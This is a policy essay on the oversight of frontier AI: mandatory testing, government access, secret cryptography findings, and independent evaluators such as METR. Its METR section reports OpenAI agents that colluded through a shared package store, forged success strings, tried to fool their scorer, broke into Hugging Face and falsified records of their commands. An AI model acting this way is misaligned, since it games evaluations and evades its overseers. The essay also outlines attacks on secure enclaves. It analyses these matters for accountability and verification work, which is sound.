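Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to make much of the voluntary testing compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, "speed limits" on AI systems that improve AI, and control of the overall pace. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

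A government with the power to block training would need much earlier access than testers usually get. An official who sees only the finished model can delay its release but can't stop the training that produced it. To act in time, the government would need the company's plans, test results from partly trained versions, and a way to confirm that the company wasn't running a larger project elsewhere.

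David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for a regulator that ends up serving the companies it regulates (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). He had argued in September that developers themselves should ensure their technology is safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that he saw the leading companies' political interests behind public alarm about AI.

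Anthropic has an interest in the rules. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The cost of compliance could also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more. One million dollars is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 5% for one that earns $20 million. A law could avoid this by exempting companies whose models are far from the frontier.

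The waiting period is harder to explain as self-protection. If Anthropic reached a new level of ability 90 days before a rival and had to wait 90 days, the rival would reach that level as Anthropic's wait ended, and would then have to wait too. Anthropic would keep its 90-day lead, and a new company far below that level wouldn't have to wait at all.

Sacks's charge is stronger against the way governments write and apply the rules. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big companies don't need to capture AI regulations because they originated them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, adds that most people who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. A new regulator would have to hire from those companies or rely on their advice. But Sacks's alternative, leaving safety to the developers, would give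 them even more control. Higher public salaries and a ban on moving straight from the regulator to a developer would address the problem more directly.

### Would testers use what they find?

A government that finds a model can break into computers also learns how to do it. The NSA, which runs the classified tests, both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. With a month of early access, it could find flaws in widely used software and exploit them before anyone repairs them. The White House's AI task force is also led by an intelligence official, the Director of National Intelligence, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

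The NSA once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use, until someone stole the tool that exploited it. In 2017 attackers used that tool to spread WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals. RUSI also describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department over using Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A department that wants a model for such work may be tempted to use a safety test to try the model out for that purpose.

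One reply is that a government can buy the model once the developer releases it, so refusing to let officials test it does little to keep it from the intelligence services. Testing also gives the government earlier access and a version without safeguards, but a contract can limit both. The June order allows for restrictions on use, though it doesn't specify them.

A civilian agency could also run the tests on the developer's computers, where the company would have a record of every request. This works well for an ordinary test but badly for a classified one, because the questions may reveal what the government knows. A judge or a legislative committee with security clearance could inspect the logs instead. Without someone like that, the public would have only the NSA's word that it used the model just for testing.

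### Political pressure on the findings

CAISI's recent history gives critics some reason to worry. Axios reported that its director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, was pushed out after four days. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that by November the center again had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. All this makes an unwelcome result harder to publish, though none of it proves that anyone changed a result.

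Companies face pressure as well. On June 12 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't easily separate foreign nationals from other customers, so it cut off everyone. RUSI reports that the order followed a disagreement over a possible way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic had also been designated a "supply chain risk" after its dispute with the defence department. A company in that position can hardly refuse a government request for voluntary access.

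RUSI sees this as another form of capture, in which the state gains influence over the companies. Without common rules on access, each company has to negotiate alone with a government that can also buy its products or restrict its exports. President Trump has favoured government stakes in AI companies, which would give the state a financial reason to want good test results.

A law could protect the testers by giving their director a fixed term, requiring them to publish each finding by a set date, and letting scientists publish a dissent if their superiors change a conclusion. A second government could also repeat the test. American and British officials jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, so neither government could quietly change the shared results. Close allies may still feel the same commercial pressure, and a government can't repeat its ally's test if the ally controls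 access to the model.

### Harms outside national security

Hatheway objects that CAISI concentrates on hacking and biological weapons and neglects concerns such as privacy and the accuracy of public information. She also notes that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" within government. The executive order's tests are narrower still and measure only hacking ability.

A security agency can reasonably start with problems that require secret knowledge. Outsiders can often look for biased answers or false information with an ordinary account, but they can't check an answer about nerve agents against classified research. Other public bodies can handle consumer protection and discrimination. But those bodies may not get the access to training data or unreleased models that some of their work requires.

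The EU gives its regulator a broader task, with a code of practice for general-purpose AI that covers loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as weapons and hacking. A single pass-or-fail result is less useful across so many harms, since a model can be safe in one respect and dangerous in another. A government report should list the harms that were tested for, so that readers don't mistake a pass on hacking for general approval.

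### Equal access for other governments

Other governments will want whatever access Washington gets, and the June order to Anthropic shows what may happen to those that rely on American permission. Its wording covered any foreign national, which would include the British government's testers. RUSI expects such measures to make Europe keener to build its own models and to push other countries towards models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese.

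Governments don't each need to hold a model's weights to get the same information about it. The EU demands access from developers that sell there, so a developer that doesn't want to comply can stay out of the European market. Other countries could set the same condition, and a company could let their officials examine the model through an interface instead of sending each government the weights. Allies could also share their results.

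Rival governments wouldn't trust each other's reports, but they can cooperate in some ways without relying on each other's tests. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A warning that an agent has escaped is useful even to a government that has never seen the model.

### How much should the public know?

Some of the secrecy around the American tests is reasonable. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass, and an exact account of a successful weapons test could help someone repeat it.

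Those reasons don't apply to much of the rest. The government could publish the name of each model it tested, how long it had access, which broad harms it looked for and whether the company refused any request. It could also say whether it found a serious problem and whether the company fixed it before release. RUSI contrasts the American arrangement with the EU's, where a published law sets out the AI Office's powers and the grounds for using them. A company or citizen who thinks the office has exceeded its powers can at least read that law.

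### Cryptography as a test of secrecy

Two sets of AI discoveries about encryption, one public and one secret, became news in the same week of late 2026. The two cases show what outsiders can do with a published result and what happens when officials ask them to act on one they can't see.

The public discoveries concern lattice cryptography, a leading way to protect data from future quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. On November 16, Anthropic sent the results to several researchers who later joined the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 outside experts. Anthropic published the papers on November 30, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day.

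The attack looks alarming if one reads only the formula. For a lattice problem of size *n*, with its other dimension fixed, the number of steps grows roughly as *n* raised to the power of a multiple of log *n*. The US standards use *n* = 256. With every hidden constant set to 1, that gives

256^(log₂ 256) = 256^8 = 2^64 steps,

which large computers can already manage. But the constants are enormous. CIRG calculated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the standards. The best earlier attacks require vastly less computation and are already impractical. CIRG recommended continuing the switch to the new standards, while expecting researchers to improve the attack.

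Other experts could check this reasoning. A day after publication, Ryan (2026) explained in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, on the blog of the security company Trail of Bits, why the results don't break lattice cryptography. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Nobody had to rely on Anthropic, which had an interest in making its model's discovery look important, or on NIST, which had an interest in defending its standards.

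The secret discoveries came to light on December 2. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that the NSA and two other US agencies said AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discoveries were separate from the lattice results, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The agencies named neither the companies nor the affected systems. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

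Secrecy probably protected people who still use the affected systems. Federal agencies have until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to replace their digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the transition. If the discoveries include a practical attack, publishing it now could give criminals years to use it. The lattice attack was safe to publish because nobody can build a computer large enough to run it. The two cases therefore don't show that openness is always better.

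The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Keeping a method secret won't protect that data if they find the method themselves. More than one company had made discoveries, so a foreign developer with a similar model might make them too.

This left operators unsure what to do. The NSA warned of a "significant threat", but its joint statement with the other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, without saying whether anyone had weakened them. It also suggested using larger versions of existing methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. A bank reading this guidance couldn't tell whether to replace its systems this month or keep to its existing schedule.

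Without clear information, rumours spread, and the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) went well beyond what the NSA had said. *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough* (Shao, 2026) described mixed messages about both the old encryption and its replacement. Some readers might have concluded that the new standards were the ones in danger and delayed switching to them, the opposite of what the NSA wanted.

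The warning has some credibility because an agency that breaks foreign codes gains little from persuading everyone to adopt stronger ones, and because Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publicly supported the advice. But the companies may have known the secret too, and none of them could show the evidence to the organisations that would have to pay for the change.

The government could let a panel like CIRG read the secret results and publish a short verdict, which might say whether the attack needs a quantum computer and how soon ordinary businesses should act. Independent experts did something similar for Clipper's secret cipher, and their verdict held up. Even a short verdict can help an attacker, though, because a capable AI system may find a flaw more quickly once it knows where to look. The panel could leave out the name of the affected method and still tell a bank whether it had weeks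 or years to act.

Officials could also commit to publishing the details once the most important systems have changed over. The public would then know when it could check whether the warning was justified.

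## Should independent evaluators hold the access, and who checks them?

A panel like CIRG could read secret findings about encryption and publish a short verdict. Independent evaluators can do the same with an AI company's records and unreleased models. They have no model to sell and no police or intelligence powers to abuse. But someone still has to give them access, and whoever does gains some influence over what they find.

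### The case for independent evaluators

An evaluator with its own income can publish a result that both the developer and the government would rather keep private. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the US civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, says outsiders also bring a wider range of expertise and perspectives than a company's own reviewers.

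Independent evaluators can also compare companies, because several rivals that won't show each other their failures may show them to the same evaluator. METR has documented dozens of cases of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What METR learned at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what an evaluator can add. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test in which an AI system must use a particular flaw to break into a program. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face instead. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26.

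Two people from METR and one from Redwood visited OpenAI's offices three times. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much larger one for their last visit. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

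To check whether OpenAI had supplied everything, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Many had been given impossible tasks that relied on a flaw nobody could exploit. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the secret string that counts as proof of success. They wrongly believed the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject a string obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it.

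About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first reported, according to The Decoder, that they broke in to steal the answers, but the investigators concluded that most of them wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Securing the answers would have done little to stop agents that already had a way to produce them.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. In about 7% of them, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

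### What the investigation could not settle

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13 and to seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and that they continued to compromise its own systems after July 13, but the investigators could not examine either matter.

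OpenAI's own report, published the same day, covers the days before and after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators did not see that report in advance or check its claims, so the public still has only OpenAI's word for much of what happened.

The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They could read what the agents did, but they couldn't change the instructions and see whether the agents would do it again.

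The AI agents that did much of the team's reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model responsible for the other 5% or so of the activity. In one case, Sol failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description. METR saw no outright lie but couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it. Using another company's model would have been safer, at least for a sample of the transcripts.

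OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR paraphrased others. It stated at the top of the report that, apart from the cuts it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, so readers at least know about the cuts and what METR thought of them.

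A later outside test of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps, and OpenAI has since widened its monitoring.

### Money and access

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR is funded mainly by donations and doesn't accept them from employees of frontier AI companies. Many other evaluators can't afford such strict funding rules. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many of them as small organisations at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess.

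Evaluators that refuse the companies' money still need their cooperation. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them done in partnership with a developer. The other three concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models' weights. None of the listed reports on closed models was done without the developer's involvement.

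In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR acknowledged that its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes similar compromises. METR offered participating companies a "silent exit option", contested relatively few redactions and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim. For its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff.

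A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong post about the Hugging Face report, argued against calling the work independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite METR again. The commenter praised the investigators but wanted them to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

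That verdict is too harsh on the findings, since METR corrected a basic point about the agents' motives and got OpenAI to hand over more data. But it is fair about the arrangement, because METR needed OpenAI's invitation and OpenAI could decide which week to leave out. An airline doesn't have that control over an air crash investigation.

Evaluators differ in how much they depend on developers. In the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten Redwood's existence. Redwood can therefore be blunter than an organisation whose main work is testing unreleased models.

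### The criticism of METR's ties

In September 2026, Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics had singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and whose members have long worried about AI. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face case is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

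METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the companies are well placed to test their models.

The timing answers the charge that Christiano had a seat on the board during the investigation, but it doesn't settle whether the investigator should work on future OpenAI cases. A rule barring people from investigating companies with which they have close family ties would settle that. Conflicts of interest that arise when staff move from developers to evaluators are harder to avoid. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, is a former OpenAI researcher, and METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Experience at a developer can help an evaluator know which records to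 ask for, but someone who left recently may be reluctant to embarrass old colleagues or may hope to return. A waiting period before staff can examine their former employer would reduce the problem but also shrink a small pool of experts.

Shared beliefs are a different matter, because they could bias a report in either direction. People who expect AI systems to escape human control may read too much into an ambiguous transcript. They may also go easy on a company run by people who share their fears. Suppose each of two evaluators would miss a serious problem 30% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, both will miss it in only

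0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

of cases. If they have the same assumptions and use the same methods, the figure could be close to 30%.

The best remedy is to have evaluators with different backgrounds repeat each other's work. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that also evaluates AI systems, told Curi that many evaluations leave out how often models create software vulnerabilities. Such a contractor is unlikely to share METR's outlook, though it has its own commercial interests. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would look hard for faults, but they would also have the most to gain from the secrets they saw.

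### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Economists have tested whether changing who picks and pays auditors makes them more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different system with 473 factories.

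About half of the factories kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories they visited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

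Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the central fund.

### Enron's auditor and the rating agencies

The collapse of the energy company Enron in December 2001, after it had hidden huge debts, was a famous failure of financial auditing. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work such as consulting. A jury later convicted Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm never recovered.

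The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. Andersen could have afforded to lose the client, and its reputation was worth far more. But the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it much more than the firm did. An AI evaluator has a similar problem if it also sells a developer security testing, or if one employee's career depends on good relations with one company.

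Credit ratings show why more evaluators may not help. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, so a strict agency could lose business to a more lenient one. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Competition for clients wasn't the only cause, since the agencies also used poor models of the housing market.

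### How far these lessons carry over to AI

Like the Gujarat factories, AI developers choose who inspects them. But a factory inspector measures particles with an instrument, and another inspector can repeat the measurement. Evaluators can more easily disagree in good faith about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, so a different conclusion from a second evaluator doesn't necessarily show that the first one cheated.

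Gujarat also had enough auditors for a random draw. In AI, few teams can test a frontier model for biological weapons knowledge or hidden deception, and the UK technology department lists skills and quality among the market's main challenges in DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. Suppose there are three qualified teams and each has a 30% chance of a disqualifying tie to a given developer. The chance that at least two are eligible, so that there is something to draw, is

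0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%.

With five teams it would be about 97%.

A random draw isn't essential, because even a single qualified team can report honestly if the developer can't turn it away, cut its fee or end its work early. A central fund would change little for an evaluator like METR, which takes no fee but depends on the companies for access. The equivalent reform for such an evaluator would be a law that requires developers to admit an evaluator someone else has chosen.

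The lesson of Enron applies more directly because it doesn't depend on the number of auditors. Even if there are only three evaluators, they can be forbidden to sell other services to the companies they examine.

### What the proposed laws would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would create two kinds of outside check. Each year, a private auditor would check whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. The largest developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their framework and safeguards are good enough. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on July 23, with no later action listed as of September.

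The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) contains an amendment to an economic development bill that offers a state-level alternative. The amendment would require an annual audit and, at least every 120 days, an independent evaluation of the models themselves. Anthropic supports it, while Google and OpenAI oppose it, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). OpenAI wants Massachusetts to copy an Illinois law that requires only annual audits. In December 2026 the provision was still before a conference committee, which will decide whether it stays in the bill.

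| | FRONTIER Act: yearly auditor | FRONTIER Act: licensed evaluator | Massachusetts Senate provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Developer | Developer, from those with a licence | Developer |
| Who licenses | Nobody, but the auditor must show competence | Commerce Department | Nobody yet; the attorney general would explore licensing |
| Who pays | Developer may pay, regardless of the result | No rule in the bill's section on these evaluators | Developer, unless another source of funding exists |
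| Protection for the outsider | Right to see the necessary records, staff and systems | The same, plus immunity from most lawsuits over catastrophes | Right to see the necessary material and the most capable models; freedom from the developer's control |
| Who publishes | Developer, with redactions | Developer, with redactions; officials receive the report at the same time as the developer | Evaluator publishes the evaluation; developer publishes the audit |

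Both bills would fix many of the problems with METR's terms. A developer couldn't refuse an evaluator the necessary records or set the scope as narrowly as OpenAI did. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed evaluator would have to report any serious limit on its access, and officials could challenge excessive redactions.

Under both bills, the developer would still choose its evaluator, so neither would adopt the central change made in Gujarat. The Massachusetts bill comes closer on payment, because the attorney general would provide or arrange shared funding if legislators set aside the money. Until then, a developer could pay its evaluator, but the evaluator must not depend on it financially, and a small organisation with few other clients would find that hard.

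Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for using the expertise and "competitive incentives" of private specialists. Those incentives could also lead evaluators to compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did. A developer that dislikes its evaluator's report could hire a more lenient evaluator next time, unless the department's rules prevent it.

A licence could counter this, because the department would have to revoke it if the evaluator failed to report inadequate safeguards in the models it evaluated. This penalty matters more because of the bill's immunity rule, under which people injured in a catastrophe could sue a licensed evaluator only for wilful misconduct. Few organisations would accept the work without some such protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them, but the protection also removes a reason to be careful.

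Licensing is also risky, because applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and officials could apply that test strictly or loosely. A strict reading might exclude METR because it has received free computing and employs people who used to work at AI labs. A government that disliked an evaluator's findings, or its ties to effective altruism, could use the test as a pretext to deny it a license.

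Anthropic's draft bill avoids that danger by requiring no licence. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, and The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic called the part that would override some state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Without licences, a law needs another way to keep out unqualified evaluators. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, a critic of the Illinois bill complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. Legislators then added rules on who could do so.

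### Which risks the bills would miss

Even honest evaluators achieve little if the law requires them to assess the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

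Both bills do well to cover models that a company uses only internally, which are an important source of risk. The Hugging Face attack involved such a model. The Massachusetts bill would also have evaluators assess how far a model can automate AI research.

Everyday harms would get less scrutiny than catastrophes. The FRONTIER Act focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An evaluator could give a company full marks while its model discriminated against job applicants or leaked private conversations. Massachusetts has the same focus but would ask its attorney general to study whether licensed evaluators should also examine smaller harms.

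The federal bill could also protect companies from stricter state rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could no longer impose their own new duties on developers for outside audits of catastrophic risk. Federal reports that might come only twice a year would then replace the Massachusetts evaluations, which would come at least three times a year. A single national system would be simpler for companies and save scarce evaluators from duplicating work, but it would leave nobody to make up for a weak federal regulator.

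### Who would check the evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether licensed evaluators are independent. Massachusetts would let its attorney general publish ratings of evaluators, based partly on how often they had found real problems. Those ratings could underrate evaluators who examine safe companies, because they have fewer problems to find.

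Repeating the work would be a more direct check. The FRONTIER Act would let officials order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much as the Gujarat researchers sent people to repeat measurements. Suppose an evaluator writes six reports a year and officials choose one report in five at random for another team to repeat. An evaluator who softened all six would have a

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

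chance of facing at least one repeat. The second team would need the same access to the model as it was at the time, so the developer would have to preserve that version. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept an encrypted copy of the main model, but no outsider could use it.

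## Can a claim be verified without handing anyone the secret?

A team that repeats someone else's safety test needs to know that the developer has supplied the same model. The simplest way to check would be to compare the weights, but the developer doesn't want to hand them over. Hurel and colleagues describe how developers restrict access for security reasons, leaving evaluators without the information they need. Cryptography and special hardware can partly solve this problem by letting someone check a fact about a secret without seeing it.

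### Fingerprints that fix the model

The hashes that reveal changes to an image file can also reveal changes to a model. A hash is commonly 256 bits long, however large the file, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same one. If a developer publishes the hash of its weights on the day of a test, it can't later pass off another model as the one tested. An evaluator on the developer's premises can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. This is easier than making a publicly checkable watermark, which needs a description of an image that survives editing, because any change to a file is supposed to change its hash.

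Hashing takes very little computation. A program that hashes a gigabyte per second would take about 17 minutes to hash a trillion-byte model. Companies that release their weights already publish hashes of the files, even for very large models.

The hash doesn't show that a model is safe, or that customers' replies come from it. Harmless changes, such as storing the weights less precisely to save memory, also produce a new hash, so a company that updates its model often would have to publish many. A hash can also reveal a secret that has few possible values. If a company publishes the hash of a test score between 0 and 100, anyone can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by appending a long random number to the score before hashing it.

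### Tests inside a secure enclave

A developer and an evaluator could test a model inside a secure enclave, which hides its data even from the machine's owner, as follows.

1. Both sides inspect the testing program and agree on its hash.
2. The enclave loads the program. The chip computes the program's hash and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This step is called attestation.
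3. The evaluator checks the report, then sends encrypted test questions. The developer sends encrypted weights. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test and releases the score, along with the hash of the weights it tested.

This protects the evaluator's questions as well as the developer's weights.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's open Llama 3.1 model inside an enclave. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has piloted a similar arrangement with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. In benchmarks of Nvidia's H100 chip, its enclave features slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%, so speed is not the main obstacle. But a frontier model runs on many chips, and the protection must also cover the connections between them.

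The evaluator still has to trust the hardware. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) says this means trusting the chip maker's master keys and built-in software, and the chip's resistance to spying through indirect clues such as timing.

In the autumn of 2025, academic teams published three attacks on enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small device fitted between the processor and the memory. Battering RAM's device cost about $50, and the other two cost less than $1,000 each. TEE.fail worked on recent Intel and AMD servers. Their memory encryption gives the same result whenever the same data goes to the same address, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeated values. The team used these to recover the keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can run any program and sign a report that the agreed one ran. The team showed that the attack could also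 undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips.

All three attacks require physical access to the machine. A bank that rents computers from a large cloud company can take some comfort in that, but an AI company being audited may own the machine itself. The enclave is much more convincing in a building that neither side controls alone, or in a sealed case that would reveal tampering. Tlaie and Farrell treat enclaves as one layer of security, alongside supervised visits and confidentiality agreements.

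### The nuclear inspector's green light

Weapons inspectors have a similar problem when they want to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead and the country that owns it wants to keep the design secret. A radiation detector could confirm this, but its full readings would reveal too much. Engineers therefore built information barriers, which enclose the detector and a small computer. The computer compares the readings with agreed values, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows only a green or a red light. American scientists demonstrated such a device to Russian officials at Los Alamos in 2000, using a real weapon component.

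The hard part is getting both sides to trust the box. The inspector may suspect that a box built by the host country always shows a green light, while the host may suspect that one built by the inspector contains a hidden recorder. Opening the box after the measurement would settle the inspector's doubts, but the host can't allow that because it may still contain secret readings.

Random choice helps. Suppose the host builds ten identical devices, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine apart. If the host rigged two or more, the inspector would certainly catch it, but if it rigged only one, there is a 10% chance that the inspector would pick that one for the measurement and miss the rigging.

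Simple parts also make an inspection device easier to trust. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier using the 6502, a 1975 processor with about 3,500 transistors. Experts can examine the whole chip, and its makers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage an inspection decades later. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, too many for either side of an AI audit to examine as thoroughly.

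Even a yes-or-no device that works as intended can leak the secret if people may use it repeatedly. Each answer can halve the range of possible values, so 20 answers can pick out one number from about a million. The two sides have to agree on the number of questions as well as the device.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It relies on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer says that multiplying tables A and B gives table C, and each has 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating the work by the ordinary method takes 10,000³, or a trillion, multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list of numbers, *r*, and see whether

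A × (B × *r*) = C × *r*.

This takes 3 × 10,000², or 300 million, multiplications. If the checker draws each number at random from about two billion values and uses the special arithmetic of these proofs, a wrong C has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing.

Proof systems apply similar checks to every step of a model's computation. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like the hashes described above. The proof then shows that those weights produced the answer. The random numbers come from a hash of everything the developer has already committed to, so the developer can't choose convenient ones.

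Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider prove that each response came from the model it committed to. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the extra computation at 70 to 95 times what running the model takes. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a competing system and compares it with FlashProve and the older zkLLM. The zkLLM time in the table comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

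| System | Model | Time to make a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run of the model | Yes |
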